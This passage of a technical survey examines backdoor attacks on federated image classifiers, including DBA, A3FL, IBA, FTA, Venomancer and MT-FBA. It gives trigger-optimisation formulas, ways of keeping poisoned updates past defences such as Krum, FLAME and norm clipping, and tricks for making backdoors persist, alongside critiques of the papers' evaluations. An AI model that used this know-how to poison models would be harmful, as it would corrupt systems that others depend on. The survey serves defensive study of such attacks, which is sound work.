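The difference between one and four clients with the whole pattern measures the effect of adding attackers. The difference between four clients with the whole pattern and four with one piece each measures the effect of splitting the pattern. The runs in each comparison used the same data and the same random selection of clients. In the main setting, the server sampled 10 of 100 clients per round, and the attack lasted 200 rounds, followed by 100 rounds of honest training. Of the experiment's 875 runs, 20 did not finish.

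Adding attackers raised the ASR in every run of all 30 settings where this was measured, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. The largest increase came with 14 attackers, and with four the increase was at most 64.6 points. Splitting had a much smaller effect, between −16.5 and +18.5 points, where both versions received the same tuning.

On two small networks, the split pattern did slightly better than the whole one when each version could use the best of two, four or six passes over the data. It had at first appeared to do as much as 56.1 points worse, because Lian and colleagues had chosen the amount of local training to suit the whole pattern, and two passes were often too few to plant a single bar.

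They also repeated DBA's test with scaled updates on CIFAR-10. After 100 honest rounds, the split pattern's ASR was 8.5 points higher than that of a lone attacker who had sent one update, which reproduces the original advantage. But four attackers who each used the whole pattern beat the lone attacker by 22.8 points, and a single attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of those four. Most of DBA's reported advantage therefore came from sending four poisoned updates instead of one.

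Splitting the trigger did help when the pieces were far apart. In DBA's usual layout, the bars are a few pixels apart, and on CIFAR-10 the split pattern ended 9.6 points below the whole one after 100 honest rounds. With one bar in each corner of the image, the split pattern ended 16.6 points above the whole one. Lian and colleagues also found gains on a second network, on greyscale CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, although the last gain was only 2.6 points.

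This contradicts Xie and colleagues' original paper, which reported a low ASR with the pieces in the four corners. They suggested that convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods, could not recognise such a widely spaced pattern. The results may differ because their attackers each sent one heavily scaled update, whereas the later corner tests used unscaled updates over many rounds. Lian and colleagues do not know whether the gain comes from the distance between the pieces or their position at the edges.

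Models trained on pieces of the trigger do not seem to need the whole pattern. In the main experiment, the best single piece reached a median of 86% of the full trigger's ASR in these models, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole pattern. No model needed all four pieces. The attackers had therefore planted several partly effective triggers, and a defence tested only on the complete pattern could miss one that still worked. Lian and colleagues checked for such misses after three kinds of repair and found none.

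Splitting did not help malicious updates get past the server either. On CIFAR-10 with the usual layout, the split pattern had an ASR of 3.0% to 8.8% and the whole pattern 9.4% to 27.7% under the defences Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust (which compares each update with one the server computes on clean data). In the corner layout, the split pattern was more resistant to repair. After the server used Neural Cleanse to reconstruct a trigger and trained the model to ignore it, the split pattern had an ASR of 58.4% and the whole one 35.4%.

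Each setting had only five paired runs, and Lian and colleagues treat everything beyond the main experiment, including the corner layout, as exploratory. The finding about extra attackers is firmer because it held in every run. In later papers, then, an attack that uses more malicious clients than its rival, or lets them take part more often, may score higher for that reason alone.

### Fitting the trigger to the model

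An attacker who controls few clients needs each poisoned update to have more effect. One way is to compute a trigger that the model sent by the server already partly responds to. Choosing the trigger and training the model are then connected problems, because the best trigger depends on the model, and the model changes when the malicious client trains it to respond to the trigger.

Qiao and colleagues write this as a two-level problem. Let $f_w$ be the classifier with weights $w$, and let $T_\xi$ be the function that adds the trigger, with adjustable parameters $\xi$. The malicious client has clean examples $D$ and selects some of them, $D'$, to poison. With $\tau$ for the target class and $\ell$ for the training loss, the outer problem is

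$$\min_w \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell\big(f_w(x),\,y\big) + \sum_{x\in D'} \ell\big(f_w(T_{\xi^*}(x)),\,\tau\big)$$

and the inner problem is

$$\xi^* = \arg\min_\xi \sum_{x\in D'} \ell\big(f_w(T_\xi(x)),\,\tau\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert T_\xi(x)-x\rVert \le \epsilon$$

The inner problem finds the trigger that best fools the model within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. The outer problem trains the model to classify clean images correctly and triggered images as $\tau$. An exact solution would require refitting the trigger after every change to the weights. Attackers instead fit the trigger with the model frozen, then train the model with the trigger fixed. This works because a few passes of local training change the model only slightly, so the trigger remains effective.

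A small example shows why a fitted trigger could require smaller weight changes. Suppose a model assigns a picture to the target class when a score exceeds zero. For one picture, the score is

$$-0.10 + 0.8\,\delta_1 - 0.6\,\delta_2 + 0\,\delta_3 + 0\,\delta_4$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel $i$, and the budget is 0.05. A fixed trigger that brightens pixels 3 and 4 has no effect at first, and training must raise both of their weights from 0 to 1 to bring the score up to zero. A fitted trigger brightens pixel 1 and darkens pixel 2. That adds 0.07 to the score without any training. Strengthening each of the two weights by 0.3 supplies the remaining 0.03.

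With a budget of 0.1, the fitted trigger would add 0.14 and need no poisoning, so it would be an ordinary adversarial example. At intermediate budgets, the attacker relies partly on the perturbation and partly on the planted weights.

The idea came from attacks on centrally trained models. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) used triggers that vary with the input. *LIRA* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to produce faint perturbations. Qiao and colleagues based their generator's design and two-phase training partly on *LIRA*.

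In a federated system, the attacker has the further problem that a trigger fitted to the malicious client's local model may work poorly on the global model, because the server averages that client's update with nine others. F3BA and CerP, two earlier federated attacks with optimised triggers, had this problem. F3BA chose a pattern that changed the model's internal response to an image as much as possible. CerP fitted the trigger and the local model together, with a penalty for moving far from the global model. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) found in *A3FL* that F3BA immediately reached 100% ASR on the attacker's local model but less than 20% on the global model in the first few rounds.

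### A3FL: a trigger that should survive unlearning

Zhang and colleagues wanted a trigger that would keep working after the global model changed. The attacker cannot predict this change because it depends on other clients' data and perhaps on an unknown defence. A3FL therefore prepares for a hypothetical case, worse than ordinary honest training, in which the server knows the exact trigger and trains the model to ignore it.

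The trigger $\delta$ has to fool both the current global model $w_t$ and a second copy $w'$ that has undergone this training:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\ell\big(f_{w_t}(x\oplus\delta),\,\tau\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(f_{w'}(x\oplus\delta),\,\tau\big)\Big]$$

$$w' = \arg\min_w \sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big(f_w(x\oplus\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $x\oplus\delta$ is an image with the trigger added. The second formula uses the true label $y$, so $w'$ learns to classify triggered images correctly.

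The malicious client first sets $w'$ equal to $w_t$. It adjusts the trigger's pixels over several steps so that both models give the target class, and then trains $w'$ for one step to resist the new trigger. After repeating this cycle many times, it adds the finished trigger to a quarter of its images, trains its local model in the usual way and sends the update. The number $\lambda$ shrinks as the two models grow less alike, because no trigger could satisfy the formula if $w'$ had completely unlearned it.

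By default, A3FL's trigger is still a square of 5 by 5 pixels in the upper left corner of the image. The attacker learns the square's pixel values but adds the same square to every image, and all malicious clients selected in a round share it. The trigger is therefore generated but not input-adaptive, and people can still see it.

In the 2023 experiments, the server sampled 10 of 100 clients per round and trained for 2,000 rounds. Every attack in the comparison was active only in the last 100 rounds, when the model had largely converged. With one malicious client and norm clipping on CIFAR-10, A3FL reached an ASR of 99.75%, compared with at most 13.9% for DBA, F3BA, CerP and Neurotoxin (which plants a fixed trigger in rarely updated weights). With five malicious clients, A3FL's ASR was still above 80% after 1,000 rounds of honest training, while the others all soon fell below 50%. A3FL lowered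 clean accuracy by at most 0.28 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues describe adding the trigger to every test image and do not mention excluding images already in the target class. If they included those images, about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set would count as successes even if the trigger had no effect, so the best rival's 13.9% would be close to complete failure. Including them can't explain a score of 99.75%, however.

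Zhang and colleagues' own ablation leaves open whether the simulated unlearning contributes much. Setting its weight to zero removes the second model from the formula and leaves a trigger fitted only to the current global model. Under norm clipping, all the weights they tried, including zero, gave ASRs within half a percentage point of one another. Under a stronger defence, the weight made a small difference when there were few malicious clients. They take this as evidence that A3FL is insensitive to its settings. It also suggests that fitting the trigger to the global model accounted for most of the success, at least while the attack was under way. The test measured ASR at the end of the attack, so the unlearning step may still help the backdoor persist afterwards. Researchers later found coding errors in A3FL, which is another reason for caution about the 2023 figures.

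### IBA: a generator and a constrained update

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *IBA*, short for Irreversible Backdoor Attack, replaced the patch with a neural network that produces a new perturbation for each image. The network, or generator, $G_\xi$ takes an image and returns a pattern of the same size, which the attacker adds to it:

$$T_\xi(x) = x + G_\xi(x), \qquad \lVert G_\xi(x)\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

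The subscript $\infty$ means that $\epsilon$ limits the change to each pixel. Nguyen and colleagues chose this limit because a limit on the total change could let the generator concentrate the change in a few pixels. Such a trigger would resemble a patch, which Neural Cleanse is designed to find.

The attack has two phases. In the first, the malicious client trains the generator to make its local model misclassify images, but sends the server an unpoisoned update. The second begins once the generator's success rate on the local model reaches a threshold, set at 85%. The client then trains the local model on equally weighted clean and triggered images, and occasionally retrains the generator so that the trigger still works as the global model changes.

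The perturbation budget also changes during the attack. A large perturbation makes the generator's task easier, while a small one is harder to see. The attacker therefore begins with $\epsilon_0 = 0.3$ and reduces the budget each round until it reaches 0.05:

$$\epsilon_t = \max\big(0.05,\ 0.3\,(1-\lambda_\xi)^{\,t-t_I}\big)$$

where $t_I$ is the round in which the second phase begins and $\lambda_\xi$ is the rate of reduction. At 1% per round, this would take about 180 rounds. On the 0-to-255 scale, the largest change to a pixel falls from 76.5 to 12.75.

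Nguyen and colleagues add two constraints on the update. One keeps the poisoned model within a set distance $\delta$ of the global model. If training moves the weights further than that, the client pulls them back. This is meant to defeat defences based on an update's length or its distance from other updates.

IBA's other constraint controls which weights carry the backdoor. The client trains on clean data, finds the weights with the smallest gradients, and averages this information over the rounds it has taken part in. It then applies the poisoned changes only to those weights. Honest clients rarely change them, so the backdoor should last longer. Neurotoxin introduced this idea in 2022. IBA combines it with a trigger that exploits what the model already responds to.

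In the main tests, each round drew 10 of 200 clients, and one malicious client took part every tenth round. Under plain averaging, backdoor accuracy was 87.13% on CIFAR-10, 99.07% on MNIST and 94.19% on Tiny ImageNet. Backdoor accuracy here differs slightly from ASR. Without any attack, it was 9.52% on CIFAR-10 and 9.25% on MNIST, which suggests that it includes images already in the target class.

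Results against defences depended on both the dataset and the distance constraint. These are the 2023 backdoor accuracy figures, in per cent.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, IBA alone | CIFAR-10, kept near the global model | MNIST, IBA alone | MNIST, kept near the global model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.63 | 83.80 | 98.03 | 99.73 |
| Norm clipping | 95.11 | 98.73 | 100.0 | 99.69 |
| RFA | 98.03 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 99.64 |
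| FoolsGold | 76.46 | 76.78 | 80.08 | 96.43 |
| Multi-Krum | 79.5 | 97.16 | 81.27 | 98.82 |
| Krum | 27.07 | 50.33 | 14.13 | 87.48 |
| RLR | 63.94 | 65.14 | 12.60 | 18.74 |

Krum and RLR stopped the basic attack almost completely on MNIST, if about a tenth of the images would count as successes even without a backdoor. Keeping the poisoned model close to the global one raised the score against Krum from 14.13% to 87.48%, because Krum favours updates that are close to the others and the generator alone did not keep them close.

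RLR still resisted the attack on MNIST, but its clean accuracy was only about 90%, compared with above 97% for the other defences. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this loss makes RLR a poor choice in practice. On CIFAR-10, RLR reduced clean accuracy only slightly, from 84.28% without a defence to 83.91%.

IBA's backdoor lasted longer than DBA's, despite IBA having one malicious client to DBA's four, each taking part equally often. On MNIST, IBA's backdoor accuracy 250 rounds after the last attack was 99.08%, compared with 38.64% for DBA. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 83.16% and 42.55%. But in these tests only IBA placed its poison in rarely updated weights, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the learned trigger and how much from the choice of weights.

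### FTA: triggered images that resemble the target class

Qiao and colleagues also use a generator, but their attack has no rule for which weights to poison and no explicit limit on the update. They expect the trigger alone to keep the update inconspicuous. If a dog image with the trigger already produces much the same internal response as a ship image, the model can classify it as a ship with weights it has already learned. The model does not need a separate connection from trigger to target, so training on triggered images should change the weights less.

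FTA solves the two-level problem in two stages whenever the server selects the malicious client. The client first freezes the current global model and trains the generator for it. It then freezes the generator and trains the local model on clean and triggered images. Qiao and colleagues also tried alternating between small steps on the generator and the model, but this made training unstable and weakened the backdoor. If the server selects the client again, it continues to train the same generator on the new global model.

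The limit on the perturbation differs from IBA's. FTA limits the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, called the $\ell_2$ norm. If the generator's output exceeds the limit, the attacker scales it down:

$$\frac{g_\xi(x)}{\max\big(1,\ \lVert g_\xi(x)\rVert_2/\epsilon\big)}$$

For CIFAR-10, the $\ell_2$ limit $\epsilon$ was 2. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if brightness runs from 0 to 1, an evenly spread change of this size alters each value by about 0.036, which is within IBA's final limit of 0.05. But the $\ell_2$ limit also allows uneven changes, so one pixel could change by the full range.

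Qiao and colleagues report that people cannot see triggers of this size on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. On Fashion-MNIST and FEMNIST, whose images have plain backgrounds, the added noise is still easy to detect. When they reduced the limit, the ASR fell, approaching zero on CIFAR-10, FEMNIST and Tiny ImageNet.

In the 2023 tests, one of the ten clients in each attacked round was malicious. Under plain averaging on CIFAR-10, FTA reached almost 83% backdoor accuracy after 50 rounds, about 60 percentage points above the average of the other attacks. On FEMNIST, the Edge-case attack was slightly faster at first. Edge-case uses unusual genuine images, in this test sevens that the attacker wants the model to read as ones, which Qiao and colleagues consider an easy task. FTA reduced clean accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points.

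FTA also did well against FLAME, reaching a success rate above 99% on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet within 50 rounds. Norm clipping weakened the rival attacks on three of the four datasets but had less effect on FTA. Qiao and colleagues conclude that FTA needs a much smaller update to fool the model. They also found that FTA's malicious updates were more similar to honest ones than a patch attack's were. Because FTA puts no separate constraint on the update, this difference is easier to attribute to the trigger.

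The evidence for the shared internal features is weaker. Qiao and colleagues used t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional data on a flat map, to plot the last convolutional layer's responses to 1,000 clean images and 100 triggered ones. The images with a patch formed a group apart from the target class, whereas FTA's images overlapped with it. But t-SNE can distort distances, and the training loss rewards only the target label, with no term for similar features. They therefore observed the resemblance in these models, but the attack does not guarantee it.

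The FTA paper also argues that its attack escapes FLIP, a federated defence that searches for one trigger common to many inputs, because FTA's trigger differs from image to image. This is plausible, but FLIP is not among the eight defences named in the paper's tests.

The main differences between the three attacks are these:

| | A3FL | IBA | FTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker learns | Pixel values in a corner patch | A generator | A generator |
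| Trigger differs by input | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on the trigger | Area of 5 × 5 pixels | Every pixel, at most 0.05 in the end | Total change, $\ell_2$ norm of 2 on CIFAR-10 |
| Adaptation to later rounds | New optimisation, with simulated unlearning | Periodic retraining of the generator | Retraining whenever the client is selected |
| Constraint on the update | None | Distance from the global model, and rarely updated weights | None |
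| Target class | One, fixed before training | One, fixed before training | One, fixed before training |

A3FL, IBA and FTA all fit the trigger to the model, which removes the main weakness of a fixed patch. A3FL's trigger is visible but works on any image. IBA and FTA produce faint triggers that vary from image to image, so the attacker must run every image through the generator. This requires digital access to the image, as does a blend over the whole picture.

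### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Some later attacks combine a learned trigger with several coordinated clients. In CoBA (2025), malicious clients jointly optimise one trigger, which they all use in full, and constrain their models to avoid detection. Lian and colleagues record a reported ASR of more than 60% after 100 honest rounds. The attackers controlled 20% of the clients, so the number of poisoned updates could partly explain this result.

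By contrast, DOPA, from August 2025, assumes a single malicious client. A3FL and IBA had already reported high scores with one, so DOPA differs mainly in designing its attack around this restriction. The restriction also makes comparisons easier to interpret if the rival attacks have one client too. Even then, the results depend on how often the server selects that client, since one attacker who sent four updates did nearly as well as four attackers in the rerun of DBA.

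A method from September 2025 tries to separate the backdoor from the main task by solving a min-max problem, in which one part of the optimisation lowers a quantity that another part raises. The earlier IBA and FTA train the local model on the sum of a loss for clean images and a loss for triggered images, so the two tasks compete for the same weights unless the attacker restricts which weights the backdoor can use. A3FL had already used a min-max problem, between its trigger and simulated unlearning, but its aim was to make the trigger survive changes to the model.

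*Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) replaces corner patches with semantics-aware triggers, which depend on what a picture shows. The idea goes back to 2018, when Bagdasaryan and colleagues used green cars and striped walls as triggers. Such a trigger can look like an ordinary part of the scene even when it changes the picture a lot, so the size of the perturbation is a poor measure of how noticeable it is. Lian and colleagues list semantic and optimised triggers among the cases where nobody has yet tested whether splitting the trigger among clients helps.

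## How can one generator serve every target class?

A3FL, IBA and FTA push every triggered image toward one class, which the attacker must choose before training. To reach a second class, the attacker would have to plant a second backdoor. A conditional generator instead takes an image and a target class and returns a perturbation for that class, so the attacker can choose the target when using the trigger. Researchers call this an arbitrary-target or target-on-demand attack.

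### How the generator receives the target

The classes in CIFAR-10 have numbers: bird is 2, cat is 3 and deer is 4. The order is arbitrary, since a cat is not halfway between a bird and a deer, so the bare number would be a poor input. The generator can instead keep a table with one row for each class. Each row is a list of numbers, called an embedding, which training adjusts along with the rest of the network. With $e_c$ for the row of class $c$, the triggered image is

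$$T_\xi(x,c) = x + G_\xi(x, e_c)$$

The generator has a table with one learned row for each target class. If the attacker chooses "ship" as the target, the generator processes the ship row together with the image to produce a perturbation. When the classifier doesn't label the perturbed image "ship", training adjusts that row and the generator's other weights. All the classes share those other weights, so training on one target can also improve the perturbations for the rest.

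A tiny linear classifier shows why the generator needs both the image and the target. Suppose that the classifier multiplies two pixel values by each class's weights, adds the results, and picks the class with the highest total. The weights are (0.3, 0.3) for ship, (0.5, 0.1) for dog and (0.6, 0.5) for truck. If each pixel can change by at most $\epsilon$, the change that most improves the score of class $c$ relative to the current class $y$ is

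$$\delta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w_c - w_y)$$

To make the model classify a dog image as a ship, the attacker darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. To make it classify the same image as a truck, the attacker brightens both. To make it classify a truck image as a ship, the attacker darkens both, even though the target is again ship.

A trained generator of this kind is deterministic. Its perturbation varies from image to image, but the same image and target always give the same perturbation. A CIFAR-10 image therefore has nine possible triggers, one for each wrong class, and they change only if the attacker retrains the generator. To produce different triggers for the same image and target, the generator would also need a random input.

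### Marksman: every class in a centrally trained model

A few earlier attacks on centrally trained models could target three or four classes, by varying the strength of one trigger or by hiding triggers in separate colour channels. *Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) extended this to every class with a conditional generator. The attacker controls all of the training and then delivers the finished model to a victim.

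The classifier trains on clean images and on triggered images with randomly drawn wrong classes as targets. The generator trains to minimise

$$\ell\big(f_w(x+g(c,x)),\,c\big) - \beta\,\lVert g(c,x)\rVert_2, \qquad \lVert g(c,x)\rVert_\infty \le 0.05$$

where $g(c,x)$ is the perturbation. The first term rewards reaching the target. The second rewards a larger total change, which seems odd for an attack that should stay invisible, but the separate limit on each pixel keeps the change faint. The second term spreads it over the whole image instead of letting it settle on a few pixels. The classifier's weights change with every batch and the generator's only about once per pass over the data, because constant changes to the generator slowed training down.

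Doan and colleagues compared Marksman with the simpler method of planting a separate trigger for each class. They built three versions of the simpler method, using different patches, different reflections laid over the image, or different ways of warping it. For each test image, they tried every class except the correct one as the target. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent when half or a tenth of the training images carried triggers.

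| Attack | CIFAR-10, half | CIFAR-10, a tenth | Tiny ImageNet, half | Tiny ImageNet, a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patch per class | 99.0 | 48.7 | 95.1 | 0.3 |
| One reflection per class | 98.4 | 73.0 | 84.3 | 13.7 |
| One warp per class | 99.9 | 30.8 | 99.9 | 37.6 |
| Marksman | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

Using a separate trigger for each target class can work if the attacker poisons half the data, but this reduces clean accuracy by 2.0 to 5.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.7 for Marksman. If the attacker poisons a tenth of the data on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, each trigger patch appears in about one training image in 2,000, and the attack fails completely.

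The comparison does not show how much of the advantage comes from conditioning, because Marksman trains its generator against the model, while the patches, reflections and warps were not fitted to it. A comparison with ten separate generators, one for each CIFAR-10 class, would have better tested whether a single network is the better choice. Either way, one shared network takes less training compute and storage than 200 separate ones.

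Neural Cleanse did not flag the Marksman models on any of the four datasets, which is unsurprising because no class stands out when every class is a target. Doan and colleagues also froze a trained generator and used it to poison the training data of a new network with a different architecture. The ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 99.9%. They conjecture that training the generator resembles a search for adversarial examples, which often transfer between models.

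### Venomancer: two stages on the malicious client

Marksman's attacker trains the whole model, which a malicious client in federated learning cannot do. *Venomancer* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the conditional generator to this setting. Khoa Doan, first author on *Marksman Backdoor*, also worked on *Venomancer*.

In the first stage, the client loads the current global model, freezes it and trains the generator for five passes over its data. Each class has an embedding with as many numbers as there are classes, so 10 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100. The generator's loss for an image $x$ and target $c$ is

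$$0.01\;\ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,c\big) + 0.99\; d(x,\,x+\delta), \qquad \delta = G_\xi(x,e_c)$$

where $d$ is a visual loss, the cosine distance between the original image and the altered one.

The attack loss still affects the generator's training despite its small weight, because the two losses are on very different scales. If the model gives the target class a probability of 10%, the attack loss is 2.30, which contributes 0.023 after weighting. Suppose the perturbation, as a vector, is a tenth as long as the image and at right angles to it. For an image of medium brightness, this is a typical change of about 0.05 per pixel. The cosine distance is then about 0.005, and so is its weighted contribution. Training therefore still favors a noticeable change to the image if it makes the model choose the target. For CIFAR-100, Nguyen and colleagues reduced the weight on the attack loss further,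 to 0.004.

Marksman and IBA limit how much the trigger can change an image, whereas the visual loss only penalizes changes, so it does not bound the change to any single pixel or image. Cosine distance also ignores the length of the vectors it compares, so if it is computed on plain brightness values, making every pixel 20% brighter does not increase the loss.

In the second stage, the client freezes the generator and trains its copy of the model on clean and triggered images with equal weights, as in IBA:

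$$0.5\;\ell\big(f_w(x),\,y\big) + 0.5\;\ell\big(f_w(T_\xi(x,c)),\,c\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label. The client then sends the update without scaling it. The paper's pseudocode follows a different order from its text, with a generator step and a model step on every batch. Qiao and colleagues had found such rapid alternation unstable in FTA.

At the end of each round, the malicious clients compare their generators and keep the one with the highest backdoor accuracy on its own client's local model. Every malicious client starts the next round from that generator. This made training more stable and the backdoor quicker to learn, but it requires the attackers to communicate throughout training. The comparison can also mislead because it uses local models. F3BA's triggers worked perfectly on the attacker's model but poorly on the global one.

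### How well it worked

In the standard set-up, the server sampled 10 of 100 clients in each of 900 rounds. Under plain averaging, backdoor accuracy was 99.83% on CIFAR-10 and 96.62% on Fashion-MNIST. When Nguyen and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 classes one at a time, backdoor accuracy was 100% for every target. CIFAR-100 is a harder test of conditioning because the generator must serve 100 targets. Backdoor accuracy there was 99.75%, but the model had already trained for 60 passes over the data before the attack, and the attackers used a larger type of generator. With the simpler type used elsewhere, backdoor accuracy was 92.20%.

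The comparisons with other target-on-demand attacks are much less informative. In one, Nguyen and colleagues modified A3FL to draw a random target for each poisoned image. A3FL adds the same patch to every image, and a model can't infer ten different targets from one patch. Unless the modified version used a different patch for each target, which the description does not mention, backdoor accuracy could not have risen much above 10%, and it stayed below that.

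The other comparison used ten digit-shaped patterns, one per class, blended into the training images at a strength of 0.001. On the 0-to-255 scale, this changes a pixel by at most about a quarter of a brightness level, so the model had almost nothing to learn from. Stronger blends of 0.015 and 0.02 reached 55% and 57% before falling to about 40%. These results show that two weak adaptations fail, but not that conditioning is the only way to reach every class.

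Nguyen and colleagues also compared their visual loss with a fixed per-pixel limit. A limit of 0.07 gave nearly the same backdoor accuracy, but the changes were visible. At 0.001, the limit they judged necessary for the images to look as clean as Venomancer's, backdoor accuracy was only 40% to 50%. An ordinary image file stores whole brightness levels, so rounding would erase a change of 0.001. If Venomancer's perturbations are similarly small, the attacker would have to feed the altered image to the model without first saving it in such a file. Doan and colleagues regarded 0.05 as invisible, so the two groups used very different standards of invisibility.

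For the tests against defences, the server sampled 20 of 200 clients and trained for 1,000 rounds on CIFAR-10. One defence, FedRAD, scores the clients using medians and trains the global model to imitate their predictions. The server needs its own data for this, here a tenth of the original training set. The figures below are in per cent.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|
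| None (plain averaging) | 68.48 | 88.08 |
| Norm clipping | 66.28 | 98.30 |
| Weak differential privacy | 10.29 | 10.71 |
| Krum | 54.83 | 86.40 |
| Multi-Krum | 55.82 | 89.01 |
| RLR | 56.56 | 71.58 |
| FedRAD | 57.74 | 93.75 |
| DeepSight | 60.73 | 92.48 |
| RFLBAT | 64.62 | 97.55 |

Under weak differential privacy, the attack succeeded only 10.71% of the time because the defense had destroyed the model's ability to classify any image, triggered or not. Clean accuracy was 10.29%, about what random guessing would give on CIFAR-10's ten classes. A model that gave every image the same label would also match the attacker's target about 10% of the time, if the attacker tried all ten targets equally often.

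The noise setting probably explains this collapse. Nguyen and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to each weight of a client's update. The network has about 11.2 million weights, so the noise has a length of about 6.7. Averaging the updates from 20 clients reduces it to about 1.5. If the server clipped updates to a length of 1, as it did in the norm-clipping test, the averaged noise was longer than the useful change in every round. Less noise might have preserved the model, but we can't tell from this test whether it would also have stopped the backdoor.

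RLR had the largest effect among the defences that left a working model, even though its vote threshold was only 2, with 20 clients voting. If the 16 honest clients split evenly on a weight, the four attackers bring the sum of signs to 4, which is enough to pass. RLR is meant to run with a threshold well above the number of attackers, so the 71.58% result does not show how well it works when set properly. But a higher threshold might have further reduced clean accuracy, which was already 12 points lower than under plain averaging.

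Five of the defences ended with a higher backdoor accuracy than plain averaging. They may have helped the attacker by excluding honest updates, but plain averaging's 88.08% is also low compared with the 99.83% in the smaller set-up, where attackers had the same share of each round. The table gives one figure per defence and no measure of variation, so small differences, such as the one between plain averaging and Krum, mean little.

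Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is also low throughout, compared with about 84% in IBA's tests without a defence. The attack seems to cause part of this gap. In the smaller set-up, clean accuracy fell from 75.68% with one malicious client per round to 71.30% with two and 69.95% with five.

### What "2% of clients" means

Nguyen and colleagues describe the attack as needing only 2% of all clients to be malicious, which is 2 out of 100, or 4 out of 200 in the tests against defences. But the malicious clients took part in every round, so they supplied a fifth of the updates in each average (2 of 10, or 4 of 20).

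Random sampling would give the malicious clients far less influence. With 2 malicious clients among 100 and 10 places per round, the server would select 0.2 of them per round on average, and about four rounds in five would include none. Over 900 rounds, they would send about 180 poisoned updates, compared with 1,800 in the experiment. To average two places per round under random sampling, an attacker would need to control about 20 of the 100 clients.

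Scheduling the attackers in advance is common in these experiments because it keeps random selection from affecting the result. It is misleading when the paper then reports the attackers' share of the population as their strength. The schedule also affects the defences. Norm clipping, for example, limits the length of each update but would still let these attackers contribute up to a fifth of the average, ten times their share of the population.

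Tests with rarer attacks partly support the 2% claim. When the two malicious clients took part only every tenth round, they sent 180 updates, the number random sampling would produce on average. Backdoor accuracy after 900 rounds was still 96.50% on CIFAR-10, 95.45% on MNIST, 90.97% on Fashion-MNIST and 98.46% on CIFAR-100. With one malicious client in every round, the figures were 95.05%, 91.87%, 83.42% and 99.23%. Venomancer therefore seems to work with few poisoned updates under plain averaging. However, if the attacks fell in rounds 10, 20 and so on, round 900 was an attack round, and accuracy may have been lower just before it. The table of defences covers only the heavier schedule, so the claim that 2% of clients can defeat those defences remains untested.

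### Several targets without a conditional generator

MulDoor is another multi-target attack on federated learning. MT-FBA and dual model replacement target several classes without conditioning a network on the target class.

*Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (Hao, Hao et al., 2025) describes MT-FBA, which produces one perturbation for each class. Each perturbation covers the whole image and, on CIFAR-10, changes each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels. The attacker can choose any target at the time of use by applying the matching perturbation, but that perturbation is the same on every image. The method requires ten stored perturbations for CIFAR-10 and would need 100 for CIFAR-100.

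The malicious clients behave honestly until the global model has nearly converged, around round 200. Each then fits a pattern for every class, using only images that already belong to that class. The ship pattern, for example, is the change that most raises the model's confidence that pictures of ships are ships. The clients average their patterns for each class, giving more weight to clients with more data, and repeat the process for 40 rounds. The paper calls this feature aggregation. The clients then add the patterns to their own training images without changing any labels. The attacker later adds the ship pattern to a picture of a dog, hoping that the pattern's ship-like features will outweigh the dog's features.

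When 30% of the clients were malicious and the clients had similar data, the ASR averaged 88.83% over the ten classes of CIFAR-10. With unequal data, the ASR rose to 93.69%, while clean accuracy fell from 89.87% to 86.70%.

Hao and colleagues also applied the finished patterns to a separate model that had trained without any attack. It still predicted the attacker's target for 77.39% of the altered images, which they call the "zero-shot" success rate. Poisoning the model added only 11.44 percentage points, so most of the attack's success came from the patterns rather than a planted backdoor. This also affects how to interpret the 90.91% ASR against FLAME, because FLAME inspects updates, and no update filter can remove a weakness that exists without malicious updates.

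*Dual Model Replacement* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) has three target classes, all fixed before training. A network hides a short message, the word "goldfish", as faint noise in an image. Noise in the left half leads to one class, noise in the right half to a second, and noise in both halves to a third. Dividing the image into quarters would allow 15 combinations, but the experiments used only halves.

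The attacker first trains a model $R$ with all three backdoors. In each federated round, it adds a fraction of the current global model $w_t$ to $R$, with $\alpha = 0.2$, and sends a scaled difference from the global model:

$$\beta\,\big(R + \alpha\,w_t - w_t\big)$$

The factor $\beta$ is 6. The attack is the model replacement of Bagdasaryan and colleagues with a different source for the backdoored model. All ten participants were active in every round, and one was malicious. On CIFAR-10, the three triggers had attack success rates of 99.60%, 98.93% and 99.86%, and clean accuracy was 84.65%, against 85.31% for a clean federated model.

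Wang and colleagues obtained these scores under conditions that favour the attack. They trained $R$ on a poisoned version of the whole training set, although the federated test divides that set among ten participants. They tested only plain averaging, not clipping, which is the standard defence against scaled updates. They also kept the model from the round that did best on the triggered test images, so the figures are maxima. Without scaling, at $\beta=1$, the average ASR was still 94.02%, which suggests that replacing the local model mattered more than scaling it.

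### Attackers with different targets

In all these attacks, the malicious clients either work together or belong to one attacker. A large federated system could also have several attackers who don't know about one another. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) studied this case with up to eight attackers, each with its own trigger and target class, and reported that they could insert their backdoors.

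Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), however, found in *Infighting in the Dark* that backdoors from existing attacks interfered with one another when the attackers had different targets. Only the dominant attacker had a high ASR at a given time, and another could take over in a later round.

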